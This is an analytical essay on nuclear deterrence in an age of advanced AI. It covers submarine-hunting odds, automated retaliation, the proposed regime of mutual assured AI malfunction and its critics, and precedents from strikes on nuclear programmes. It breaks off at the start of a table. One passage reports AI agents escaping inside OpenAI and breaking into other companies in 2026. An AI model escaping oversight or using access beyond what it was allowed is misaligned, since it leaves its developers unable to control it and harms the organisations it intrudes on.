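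A stable nuclear balance may also encourage smaller wars. If two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to fight through proxies or seize minor advantages. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces the history of this idea. Most writers credit it to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder, but Krepon found that Snyder had added in the same essay that "one could argue precisely the opposite."

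India and Pakistan are the usual test of the paradox. They fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and further crises followed attacks on India's parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008. Krepon treats these conflicts as examples of the paradox, but *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) disputes that reading. Pakistan has the weaker army, so if escalation were unlikely, its nuclear weapons would do little to stop India from hitting back. On this account, Pakistan could support attacks because escalation was a serious danger. The two mechanisms may operate in different places. According to *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, many analysts think the paradox is at work, or likely to arise, between NATO and Russia and between the United States and China.

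### Deterrence or luck?

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and chose not to alert his superiors (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The system had reported only five missiles, and Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. The United States had its own false alarm in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live system and screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack.

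Optimists such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz say that fear of nuclear war made leaders cautious, and that every crisis ended short of disaster. His critic Scott Sagan studied American accidents and false alarms and concluded that safety had depended partly on luck. As the earlier calculation about eighty years without nuclear use indicated, the absence of nuclear war cannot settle whether caution or luck prevented it. The near-accidents do not settle it either, because in each case something went wrong and was then put right. But they are a strong argument against complacency. If five false alarms had each carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the world would still have had a 59 per cent chance of escaping all five.

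Schelling's theory also makes it hard to separate deterrence from luck in explaining why nuclear war was avoided, because the possibility of an accident is part of what frightens both sides. Governments that rely on this fear must sometimes come close to an accident. Krepon notes that the worst American-Soviet crises, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, came in roughly the first fifteen years, before the rivals had learned each other's limits. AI that changed what each side could do or see might force rivals to learn those limits again.

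### How good must a finder be?

The second strike depends heavily on weapons that move and hide, especially missile submarines and launchers on lorries. Suppose a state has 12 submarines at sea, and an attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability *q*. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*^12. The last column adds 100 mobile launchers with the same *q*.

| Chance of destroying each target | At least one of 12 submarines survives | At least one submarine or launcher survives |
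|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 11% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 11% |

A detection system that succeeds nine times in ten would be a great success in ordinary warfare but would probably fail to disarm this state. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 12 submarines, the attacker needs *q* to be about 99.92 per cent. Even one surviving submarine matters because an American missile submarine carries about twenty missiles, most with several warheads. By Brodie's standard, even an 11 per cent chance of retaliation might deter an attack, since few leaders would risk their largest cities at those odds, though a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might.

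Assuming that each submarine's survival is independent of the others' favours the defender. If a single breakthrough would expose either all the submarines or none, and had a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that any survived would be 10 per cent instead of 72 per cent. An AI that became somewhat better at hunting individual submarines would therefore be less dangerous than one that discovered a weakness they all shared, such as a sound that every vessel of the class makes.

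An attacker also has to keep tracking targets after finding them, because they move. A submarine that moves at five knots for a day after its pursuer loses contact could be anywhere in an area larger than England. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres during the half-hour flight of a long-range missile. The attacker has to track every target at once and strike them all at almost the same time, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. A leader who ordered such a strike on the advice of a superintelligence would be risking the country on an untested prediction.

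### Hiding with AI

Rehman's Modern War Institute essay describes how advanced AI might find hidden nuclear forces by combining data from many sensors and noticing tiny temperature changes or wakes in the sea. He also mentions neutrinos from missile exhausts, but chemical rockets are not a useful source of them. Nuclear reactors do emit neutrinos, but physicists detect only a minute fraction of them, even with detectors weighing tonnes beside a power station.

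Rehman expects AI to speed up the contest between hiders and finders without ending it, because AI also helps the hider. Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment. A state could surround its submarines with underwater drones that copy their sound, or insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. Suppose 48 convincing decoys accompany the 12 submarines, and an attacker can destroy 30 of the 60 contacts. The chance that those 30 include all 12 real submarines is less than one in 4,000.

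Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who has written a book on AI and nuclear warfare, thinks AI may thicken the fog of war for this reason. Rehman quotes his warning that a world where deception dominates seems incompatible with strategic stability as Westerners have usually understood it, though Geist finds the consequences of such a world "far from obvious". Governments unsure of the military balance might build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but they might also hesitate to strike first because they could never be sure they had found all of the enemy's weapons.

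Deception helps with Wohlstetter's second hurdle, surviving an attack, but makes the third, deciding to retaliate and communicating that decision, harder. An attacker fooled by a forged image of a submarine wastes a weapon, which helps protect the real submarines. The people who command them are harder to protect, because a forged message from a president could start a war or stop a legitimate order.

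Whether AI could give one side a disarming advantage depends partly on the kind of AI. Better analysis cannot recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. A superintelligence might invent new sensors, but somebody would still have to build them and spread them across the oceans, which would take time and might alert the other side. An attack on command networks would need much less equipment and might disable many weapons at once.

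### Would the winner of an AI race rule the world?

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib ask whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the rest. They define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the answer depends more on nuclear deterrence than on who finishes first. The winner cannot conquer rivals that can still retaliate, but if AGI lets one country disable another's arsenal, that country could threaten nuclear attack without fear of reprisal.

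Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligent systems will locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but far from obvious, and they warn against imagining AI that can do anything. Nuclear weapons rely on old and simple technology, their locations are closely guarded secrets, and they are not connected to any network, so hackers cannot reach them directly. Seawater also limits how far a submarine's faint noise can travel and still be usable.

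They are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so assassinating the president with a drone could delay the response. Brodie worried about the concentration of leaders in Washington for a similar reason. A government can reduce the danger by letting more people order a launch or by giving instructions in advance. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

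Goldstein and Salib worry more about what governments would do if they expected AGI to disarm them. Some might delegate launch authority to lower-level commanders, while others might build systems that fire automatically unless somebody sends a coded signal at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter an attacker able to stop its missiles. In Schram's model, decentralised and automated launch decisions raise *n*, the rate of nuclear accidents. A state might therefore make war more likely by protecting itself against a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out. It might also try to stop the rival's AI project by sabotage, which is the idea behind the proposed regime of mutual assured AI malfunction.

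Even a secure arsenal would protect only what its owner could credibly threaten nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to start more proxy wars and win more of them, in line with the stability-instability paradox. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not use a nuclear threat to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

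### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not establish a link with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official who operated the system, so a person still made the final decision. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leaders. Some of the people who worked on it later said that it also gave those leaders a reason to wait when a warning was uncertain. But because the Soviet government kept the system secret, it was better suited to reassuring Soviet leaders than to deterring the United States.

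Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand to deter attacks on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a state would use automation to support aggression. They gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out. Automation thus seems to solve Schelling's problem of credibility by removing the person who might decide not to carry out the threat.

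*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the detailed account of the study, describes a second experiment with about 1,060 members of the British public. Participants in the first experiment read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, but the researchers left this out of the second because a real system might include an override. That possibility weakens the threat, since a government would find it hard to prove that it had no way to stop the machine. Survey participants also risk nothing by standing firm or backing down, so the experiment is better evidence that leaders might be tempted to automate than that the threat would work.

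### Official positions on human control

Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter. According to Rehman, Russia is also the only state to have said it is willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed weapon, the underwater vehicle Poseidon. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China, by contrast, agreed in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

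General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon has given nuclear operations lower priority than its other uses of AI, although work continues on such tasks as protecting command networks from hackers. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop early-warning technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude.

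Such tools could prevent another false alarm like the one in 1983 by recognising a faulty sensor. But Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political context that reveals whether it is an attack. Suppose that on a given day there is a one-in-a-million chance of a real attack and a one-in-10,000 chance that the warning system gives a false alarm. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 per cent. If AI removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Officers would have good reason to trust the system more, even though ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test the system on.

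A promise to keep a human in charge does not guarantee that the human can assess a threat independently. Petrov had both time and reason to doubt his computer. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control would mean if officials depended on AI to assess a threat, or had too little time to do without it. It wants every nuclear-armed state to commission independent reviews of how AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. It notes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many people who run nuclear forces do not understand advanced AI.

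## Could states deter each other from building superintelligence?

Goldstein and Salib feared that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might sabotage its rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments could use the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which the great powers threaten to wreck any project that would give one state sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time and now leads AI at Meta.

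The argument that states could deter each other starts with a state that is behind. If its rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival can invent weapons faster than anyone can answer them, and may be able to make nuclear deterrence ineffective. If the rival loses control of it, everybody is in danger. Either way, the state that is behind has a reason to stop the project before it finishes. It also has the means, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A government that understands this should not expect its rivals to allow a bid for dominance.

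The threatened attacks form a ladder, so that a racing state has chances to back down:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Missile or drone strikes on data centres.
5. Attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds some more severe steps to the escalation ladder, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above a country to burn out its electronics.

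The main red line is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Ordinary commercial AI would be permitted. To keep the regime stable, governments would tell each other in advance what they would attack and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike killed few people, and accept some inspection. They would also avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that nobody could sabotage them. The 1972 treaty on missile defences followed similar logic by leaving most of each superpower's territory exposed to attack.

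### A threat to stop, not to punish

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state retaliates after it is attacked. It doesn't need to discover the attacker's plans beforehand, because the destruction of a city is obvious. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to act before its rival succeeds in building superintelligence. The state must notice what is happening inside the rival's computers, decide that it is dangerous and stop it.

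A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), explains why punishment might come too late. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking first pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 1, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth about 112. With a 10 per cent chance, the leader needs one worth about 9,000. A secure second strike pushes *π* towards zero and the required prize towards infinity, so both sides can safely wait. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is no longer safe because the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. The loser's inability to retaliate is an assumption of the model, and Goldstein and Salib gave good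 reasons to doubt it. But the case for MAIM depends on the same assumption, because a state that could still retaliate after losing the race would have much less reason to risk a war beforehand.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could successfully strike first, whereas MAIM would institutionalise such strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the structures differ. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. This is a fair answer, but if MAIM does not work like MAD, its supporters cannot cite the decades without nuclear war as evidence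 for it. They must rely instead on the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, which is much less encouraging.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat was credible and the result would be stable. In Mazarr's later restatement of the argument, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The three RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

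Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can deter others from sabotaging its AI projects. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a great power could readily carry out sabotage. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think the instability critics object to comes from the race itself. Even without a written doctrine, rivals would fear a bid for superintelligence, and poor intelligence would make them nervous.

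Hendrycks and Khoja are convincing about the milder forms of attack. States already hack each other, and a government could plausibly corrupt a training run without expecting a war. Threats of more severe attacks are much harder to believe. A long-range missile aimed at a data centre in Texas looks like a nuclear missile on radar, and American commanders would have about half an hour to decide which it was. One of the paper's own examples also undercuts its case. To show that vague threats can deter, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems keen to find out exactly which attacks would provoke one. If that threat works, it also deters China from sabotaging American data centres.

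The objection that states would feel pressure to strike first is weaker early in a race than the nuclear comparison suggests. A nuclear first strike can benefit the attacker because it destroys weapons that would have been used to retaliate. Destroying a rival's data centre does not protect the attacker's own data centres, because the rival's hackers and missiles are elsewhere. The pressure grows near the end of the race because a state that completed a superintelligence might use it to block any attack, as Mazarr notes. A rival that waited for better evidence could therefore be too late to stop it.

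### What does a racing state lose by trying?

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a credible threat might still fail to deter, because halting AI development would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). A state would lose its programme either way, so it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the punishment will outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial, and he doubts that sabotage can prevent much, because developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players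 often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed AI development a little on both sides. He had not yet seen a case where hacking or even bombing stopped it.

Sabotage would have to succeed almost every time to deter a state that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than it costs. Suppose a project costs *K* and would bring its owner *W*, and the only penalty for trying is the loss of the project. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of finishing is above *K*/*W*. If superintelligence is worth a hundred times what it costs, saboteurs must stop more than 99 per cent of attempts. Dunn had asked for practically infallible inspection for much the same reason.

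Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down. It might avoid the most dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion, because they would attract the heaviest attacks. If it kept going and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe any state would race at all costs if it expected this response.

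This reply is mostly a concession to the objection. Sabotage could delay a state racing to build superintelligence, and the delay may be valuable, but a state that carries on regardless has not been deterred. The next steps would have to hurt it more than losing a data centre, which brings back the threat of war.

Even so, a state would lose less by stopping than by being sabotaged, contrary to the RAND argument that the losses are equal. A government that stops can use its chips for other work and demand that its rival stop too. If it is sabotaged instead, it gets neither benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence slows both sides, so a state that gives up speed also gains some safety from its rival. Delaney similarly expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would accept limits on its own AI in exchange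 for limits on American AI. The prospect of a joint halt may do more to restrain a racing state than the threat of sabotage.

### Anonymous sabotage and inattentive governments

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. One condition is being able to identify the attacker. A country under nuclear attack would normally know who launched the missiles, but a hacker with advanced AI could imitate another country's code and habits. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that identifying the attacker does not matter, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation and a corrupted training run is useless no matter who corrupted it.

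Anonymity can protect a state that carries out a single act of sabotage, but it undermines the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, in which small early attacks warn a racing government that it has crossed a line. An anonymous fault in a training run doesn't deliver that warning. Engineers may mistake it for a bug, as Iranian engineers did for months while American and Israeli malware was destroying their equipment, or their government may blame the wrong country. A state that wants its warning understood has to claim responsibility for the attack and expect a response.

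Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments will see the danger in time. People regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, and leaders would have to reverse that view while still unsure what superintelligence could do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers routinely prepare such operations, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

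This is probably right about spying and hacking, which need little approval from the top. Missile strikes would risk nuclear war, and a leader would have no reason to take that risk unless convinced that superintelligence was close and would be decisive. There is little sign of that belief in Beijing. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

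Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and changing them changes the result considerably. It would be 51 per cent if each step had an 80 per cent chance, and 12.5 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance. But they are a useful corrective to the claim that MAIM simply describes how great powers will behave, because they show that the whole chain can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

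### A red line that arrives late

Abecassis thinks intelligence recursion is a poor place for a red line. It might produce superintelligence before anyone could identify it and respond, and by the time it begins, a rival has almost no margin for error. A racing state could also approach it gradually, automating slightly more of its research each month so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it turned out to be shorter. They also argue that a red line need not be exact, since courts enforce words like "reasonable" and governments can clarify a vague threat by talking to each other. They agree, however, that "AGI" is too vague a term to use.

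Nobody can settle the disagreement about speed in advance. But the slicing problem is worse than the reply implies, because a laboratory can get most of the benefit of automation without crossing the line into fully autonomous research. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research almost instantly, while people take as long as before over the rest. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. At 50 per cent automation, it is twice as fast. At 90 per cent, a laboratory could make ten years' progress in one while still leaving a tenth of the work to people. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents to build AI is arguably already the beginning of such a process.

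Abecassis also noticed that the plan is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The 2025 reply describes deterrence as a natural route to transparency but doesn't explain how the first step would work. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can at least see a chip factory, but states would have to give up or postpone many harmless uses of AI along with the dangerous one.

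### What would the evidence look like?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may misjudge a rival's progress toward superintelligence. The United States might watch China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm that made the chips almost irrelevant. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its methods, so the rival can never be sure whether it is being monitored or robbed.

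AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would need huge amounts of electricity and many well-known researchers, and that intelligence agencies could track both. This is a good argument that nobody could hide the computers, but agencies still might not know what the computers were doing, because the same data centre could serve customers in the morning and run automated research at night.

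Hendrycks and Khoja say that Arnold's objection, too, applies to any race. Poor visibility is dangerous in any race, but MAIM makes it more dangerous, because a government that has promised to attack before its rival finishes must decide what to do about every doubtful report. Without that promise, it could wait for a better report.

The detection of the first Soviet bomb shows that even good evidence of a rival's weapon may help little. The Soviet Union tested the bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska, carrying paper filters to catch dust, picked up radioactivity above the alarm level. This was the air force's 112th alert, and natural causes had set off the previous 111.

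More aircraft went up, the British joined in, and chemists separated the elements in the dust. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces many radioactive substances that decay at different speeds. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms in a little under three days, and barium-140 in about thirteen. After ten days, about 8 per cent of the molybdenum remains but 58 per cent of the barium, so the ratio between them shows how long ago they formed. In this dust, the ratios between different pairs of substances all gave the same moment in late August. Only a bomb could explain that, because a reactor makes these substances over weeks or months, so the ratios would have given different dates.

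Some officials still did not accept that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, the CIA was still circulating its estimate that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, preferred to think that a reactor had exploded. A panel of scientists led by Vannevar Bush, which included Oppenheimer, reviewed the data and confirmed the test, and Truman announced it to the public on 23 September. Yet in January 1953, a week after leaving office, Truman said he was not convinced the Russians had a working bomb. He and Johnson had trusted the forecasts for years, and few people in government understood the chemistry well enough to persuade them that the forecasts were wrong.

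No known signal would identify a superintelligence as clearly as that dust identified a bomb. Heat and power use show that chips are busy, and shipping records show roughly how many chips a country has, but neither shows what the AI running on them can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that even the tests developers use to measure its abilities are imprecise. A spy or a worried employee could provide much better evidence, but fewer people would see the research as AI took over more of it.

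Accidents may be the most likely source. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year by campaigners against superintelligence, dates the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May 2026. (So8res is Nate Soares, who wrote the book of the same title with Yudkowsky.) The agents began breaking into other companies in July, and OpenAI gave its first public account at the end of that month. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner. If they didn't, they learned of the first escapes more than two months after they happened, even though OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

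The dust would also have come too late for MAIM, since it proved that the Soviet Union had already built a bomb. Nuclear programmes do give off earlier signs. For instance, extracting plutonium from reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a gas that instruments can detect from a distance. MAIM needs a similar trace that only the dangerous step in AI development would leave, and nobody has found one.

Governments' own use of AI may also cause false alarms. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A claim that a Chinese laboratory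 had begun intelligence recursion would be much harder to disprove in the time available than a claim about a ship's cargo, which can be checked by looking in the hold.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption. Strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability. States have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes since the 1940s and have carried out several.

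The closest nuclear precedent for a contest between the United States and China over superintelligence is China's own bomb programme, which nobody attacked. American officials watched the programme from about 1960, and President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be intolerable. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, find out whether Khrushchev would join or tolerate action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

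American intelligence had found China's test site, but analysts expected a plutonium bomb and doubted that China would have enough material before the end of the year. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not ready. Bombing the suspected plutonium works would have started a war without stopping the test. Holding back also did less harm than Kennedy had feared, since China did not become reckless, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but also held back.

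On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, though inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard for Iraq to use the reactor for a bomb unnoticed. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. By a common estimate, its nuclear workforce grew from about 400 scientists to about 7,000. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned a drifting weapons programme into a determined one. Inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

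Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. This computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, which MIRI puts at 11 per cent of those it could have affected. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, kept enriching uranium and built up its own hacking forces. By comparison, Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service.

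In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. American intelligence estimated early on that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months; in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Before the attacks, inspectors reported that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to bomb grade. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and they could no longer say where all of the uranium was.

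American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much larger war that killed Iran's supreme leader and spread across the Gulf. In written testimony the following month, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, wrote that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. If she was right, the strikes did the physical damage they were meant to do. They still did not give the attackers enough confidence to leave Iran alone, and inspectors had not regained access to the uranium when the second war began.

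The clearest success is Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, which Syria never rebuilt. Syria had one vulnerable plant and little means of replacing it, whereas the United States and China have many data centres, large construction industries and thousands of people who know how to train a model. Sabotage might delay them by a year or two, enough for the modest version of MAIM if governments used the time to reach an agreement. But Iraq, Syria and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons, and they were much smaller than China, whose nuclear programme the United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking before deciding against it.

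### Resilience instead of sabotage

In 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would invest in intelligence about the other's progress and in early warning of misuse or loss of control, and each would keep its own AI from falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make itself hard to cripple by dispersing and hardening data centres, strengthening cyber defences and preparing society to keep working through disruption. Mazarr wants this resilience to serve the purpose that secure retaliation did in the Cold War. A state confident that it could survive and answer an AI-driven attack would not need to stop its rival's research.

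*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, makes a similar proposal. It also draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

Mazarr's plan depends on progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields. Many of its advantages would take years to become useful, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment would let one country dominate. The greater danger would be a series of separate shocks, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that caused harm on its own, and Mazarr thought the first might come within months.

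That forecast has held up well. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 were serious, but none gave any country mastery over another. No government is known to have attacked a rival's data centres in response to the year's advances, which fits Mazarr's expectation that leaders would stay calm.

The assumption that no field will see a sudden jump looks weaker. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a security crisis. General progress can be fairly smooth while a particular skill reaches a dangerous level sooner than even the developer expects. Hacking is also the skill that matters most for sabotage and for attacks on nuclear command systems.

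Gradual progress can also open a large gap if it accelerates. Suppose one country is six months ahead when automated research makes its laboratories ten times as fast. Over the next six months, it will make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace, while its rival makes only six months' worth, though each week's progress may look small. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as facts, and that leaders who came to expect a sudden shift might act as MAIM predicts.

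His remedy could then make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or covertly sabotage, a regime like MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes. Hardened data centres reassure a rival that believes in gradual progress, but to one that doesn't, they look like preparation for a final sprint to superintelligence and leave it no option short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would leave data centres exposed for that reason.

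The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because MAIM requires states to keep their AI projects vulnerable but not their hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. Whichever theory it believed, a government could protect all three now and decide later whether to put its largest data centres beyond a rival's reach.

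## What can the United States and China take from Cold War arms control?

The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies throughout the Cold War, but from 1963 they supplemented their threats with agreements on how to communicate in a crisis, where they could test bombs and eventually how many missiles each could keep. The United States and China have begun to negotiate about AI, and their agreements so far resemble the modest steps of 1963 more than the weapons limits that came later.

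### Seven agreements and their results

| Agreement | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow | Leaders used it in several crises, and a modern version still exists |
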